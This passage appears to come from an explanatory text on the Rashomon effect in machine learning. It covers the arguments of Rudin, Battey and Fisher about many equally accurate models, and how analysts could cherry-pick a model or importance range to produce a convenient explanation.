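### Opportunity, arbitrariness or unfinished science

Researchers who accept that many good models exist still disagree about what this implies. Rudin and colleagues (2024) see mainly an opportunity. If for every complex model there is a simple one that behaves almost identically, a large and varied set of good models must include simple ones. On the credit data, a decision tree with seven endpoints came within about two percentage points of the most accurate model they tried. They want analysts to search the whole set for a model that is also fair or easy to check, and they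 think high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models by default. An interpretable model needs no separate explanation, because people can read how it reaches a decision.

The variety among equally accurate models can make an unfavourable decision look arbitrary to the person who receives it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) point out in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* that if one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant may have grounds to question the decision. They cite earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability".

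Their remedy makes the good models agree. One of their three methods repeatedly selects the two models that disagree most. On held-out cases where the two differ, it takes the model that predicts worse on those cases and moves its predictions towards the actual outcomes and the average of all the models. In their experiments, this often brought disagreement close to zero while accuracy stayed competitive. However, it cannot correct an error that all the models share.

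Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. If X2 were an exact copy of X1, a model that used only X1 could make the same prediction for each applicant as a model that used only X2, but the explanation would be X1 for one model and X2 for the other.

Rudin co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible. A lender can use the freedom to choose a better model and still owe applicants a justification for the choice.

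Battey and colleagues consider an arbitrary choice between well-fitting models acceptable for prediction but misleading in science, because different models correspond to different scientific explanations. They trace this view to the statistician David Cox, who observed in 1968 that several small sets of variables often fit the same data. They recommend reporting a confidence set of models, then narrowing it down, for example with a carefully designed experiment.

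Breiman used the Rashomon effect to question the relevance of statistical models, which describe how the data arose. Battey and colleagues reject that conclusion. For them, many compatible models mean that the search for the true one is unfinished. This depends on their assumption that one of the models under consideration, with only a few variables, generated the data. Fisher and colleagues assume the opposite, as their title *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* indicates. If no model in the class is true, the good models can still show how much accurate prediction depends on a variable, but no experiment can identify a true one among them.

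### Choosing the convenient explanation

Someone who can choose among models that predict well can also choose among explanations. Suppose a lender uses the logistic regression from the credit comparison and doesn't want to admit how much that model relies on the share of the credit limit in use. The lender could publish an analysis of the additive risk model, which is slightly more accurate and has no measurable reliance on that variable. The numbers would be correct, but they would describe a model the lender does not use.

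If the lender switched to the additive model, the explanation would be accurate. But the new model might still recover the same information from other variables, so low reliance on one contested variable does not show that the lender has solved the underlying problem.

A scientist can make a similar choice while being honest about which model they fitted. If several good models rank different genes first, the scientist may be tempted to publish the one whose top gene fits their theory. Reporting the full range of that gene's importance would show readers that other good models rely on it less.

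An analyst can also choose a range to suit a conclusion. Someone who wanted to call X1 indispensable in data set B could report only the range for a tolerance of 0.01, the strictest tried earlier. Fixing the model class, the reference model and the tolerance before computing any range makes this harder, and so does reporting the range at several tolerances. If a model is in use, the analyst should also publish that model's reliance next to the range, so readers can see where it lies among the alternatives.
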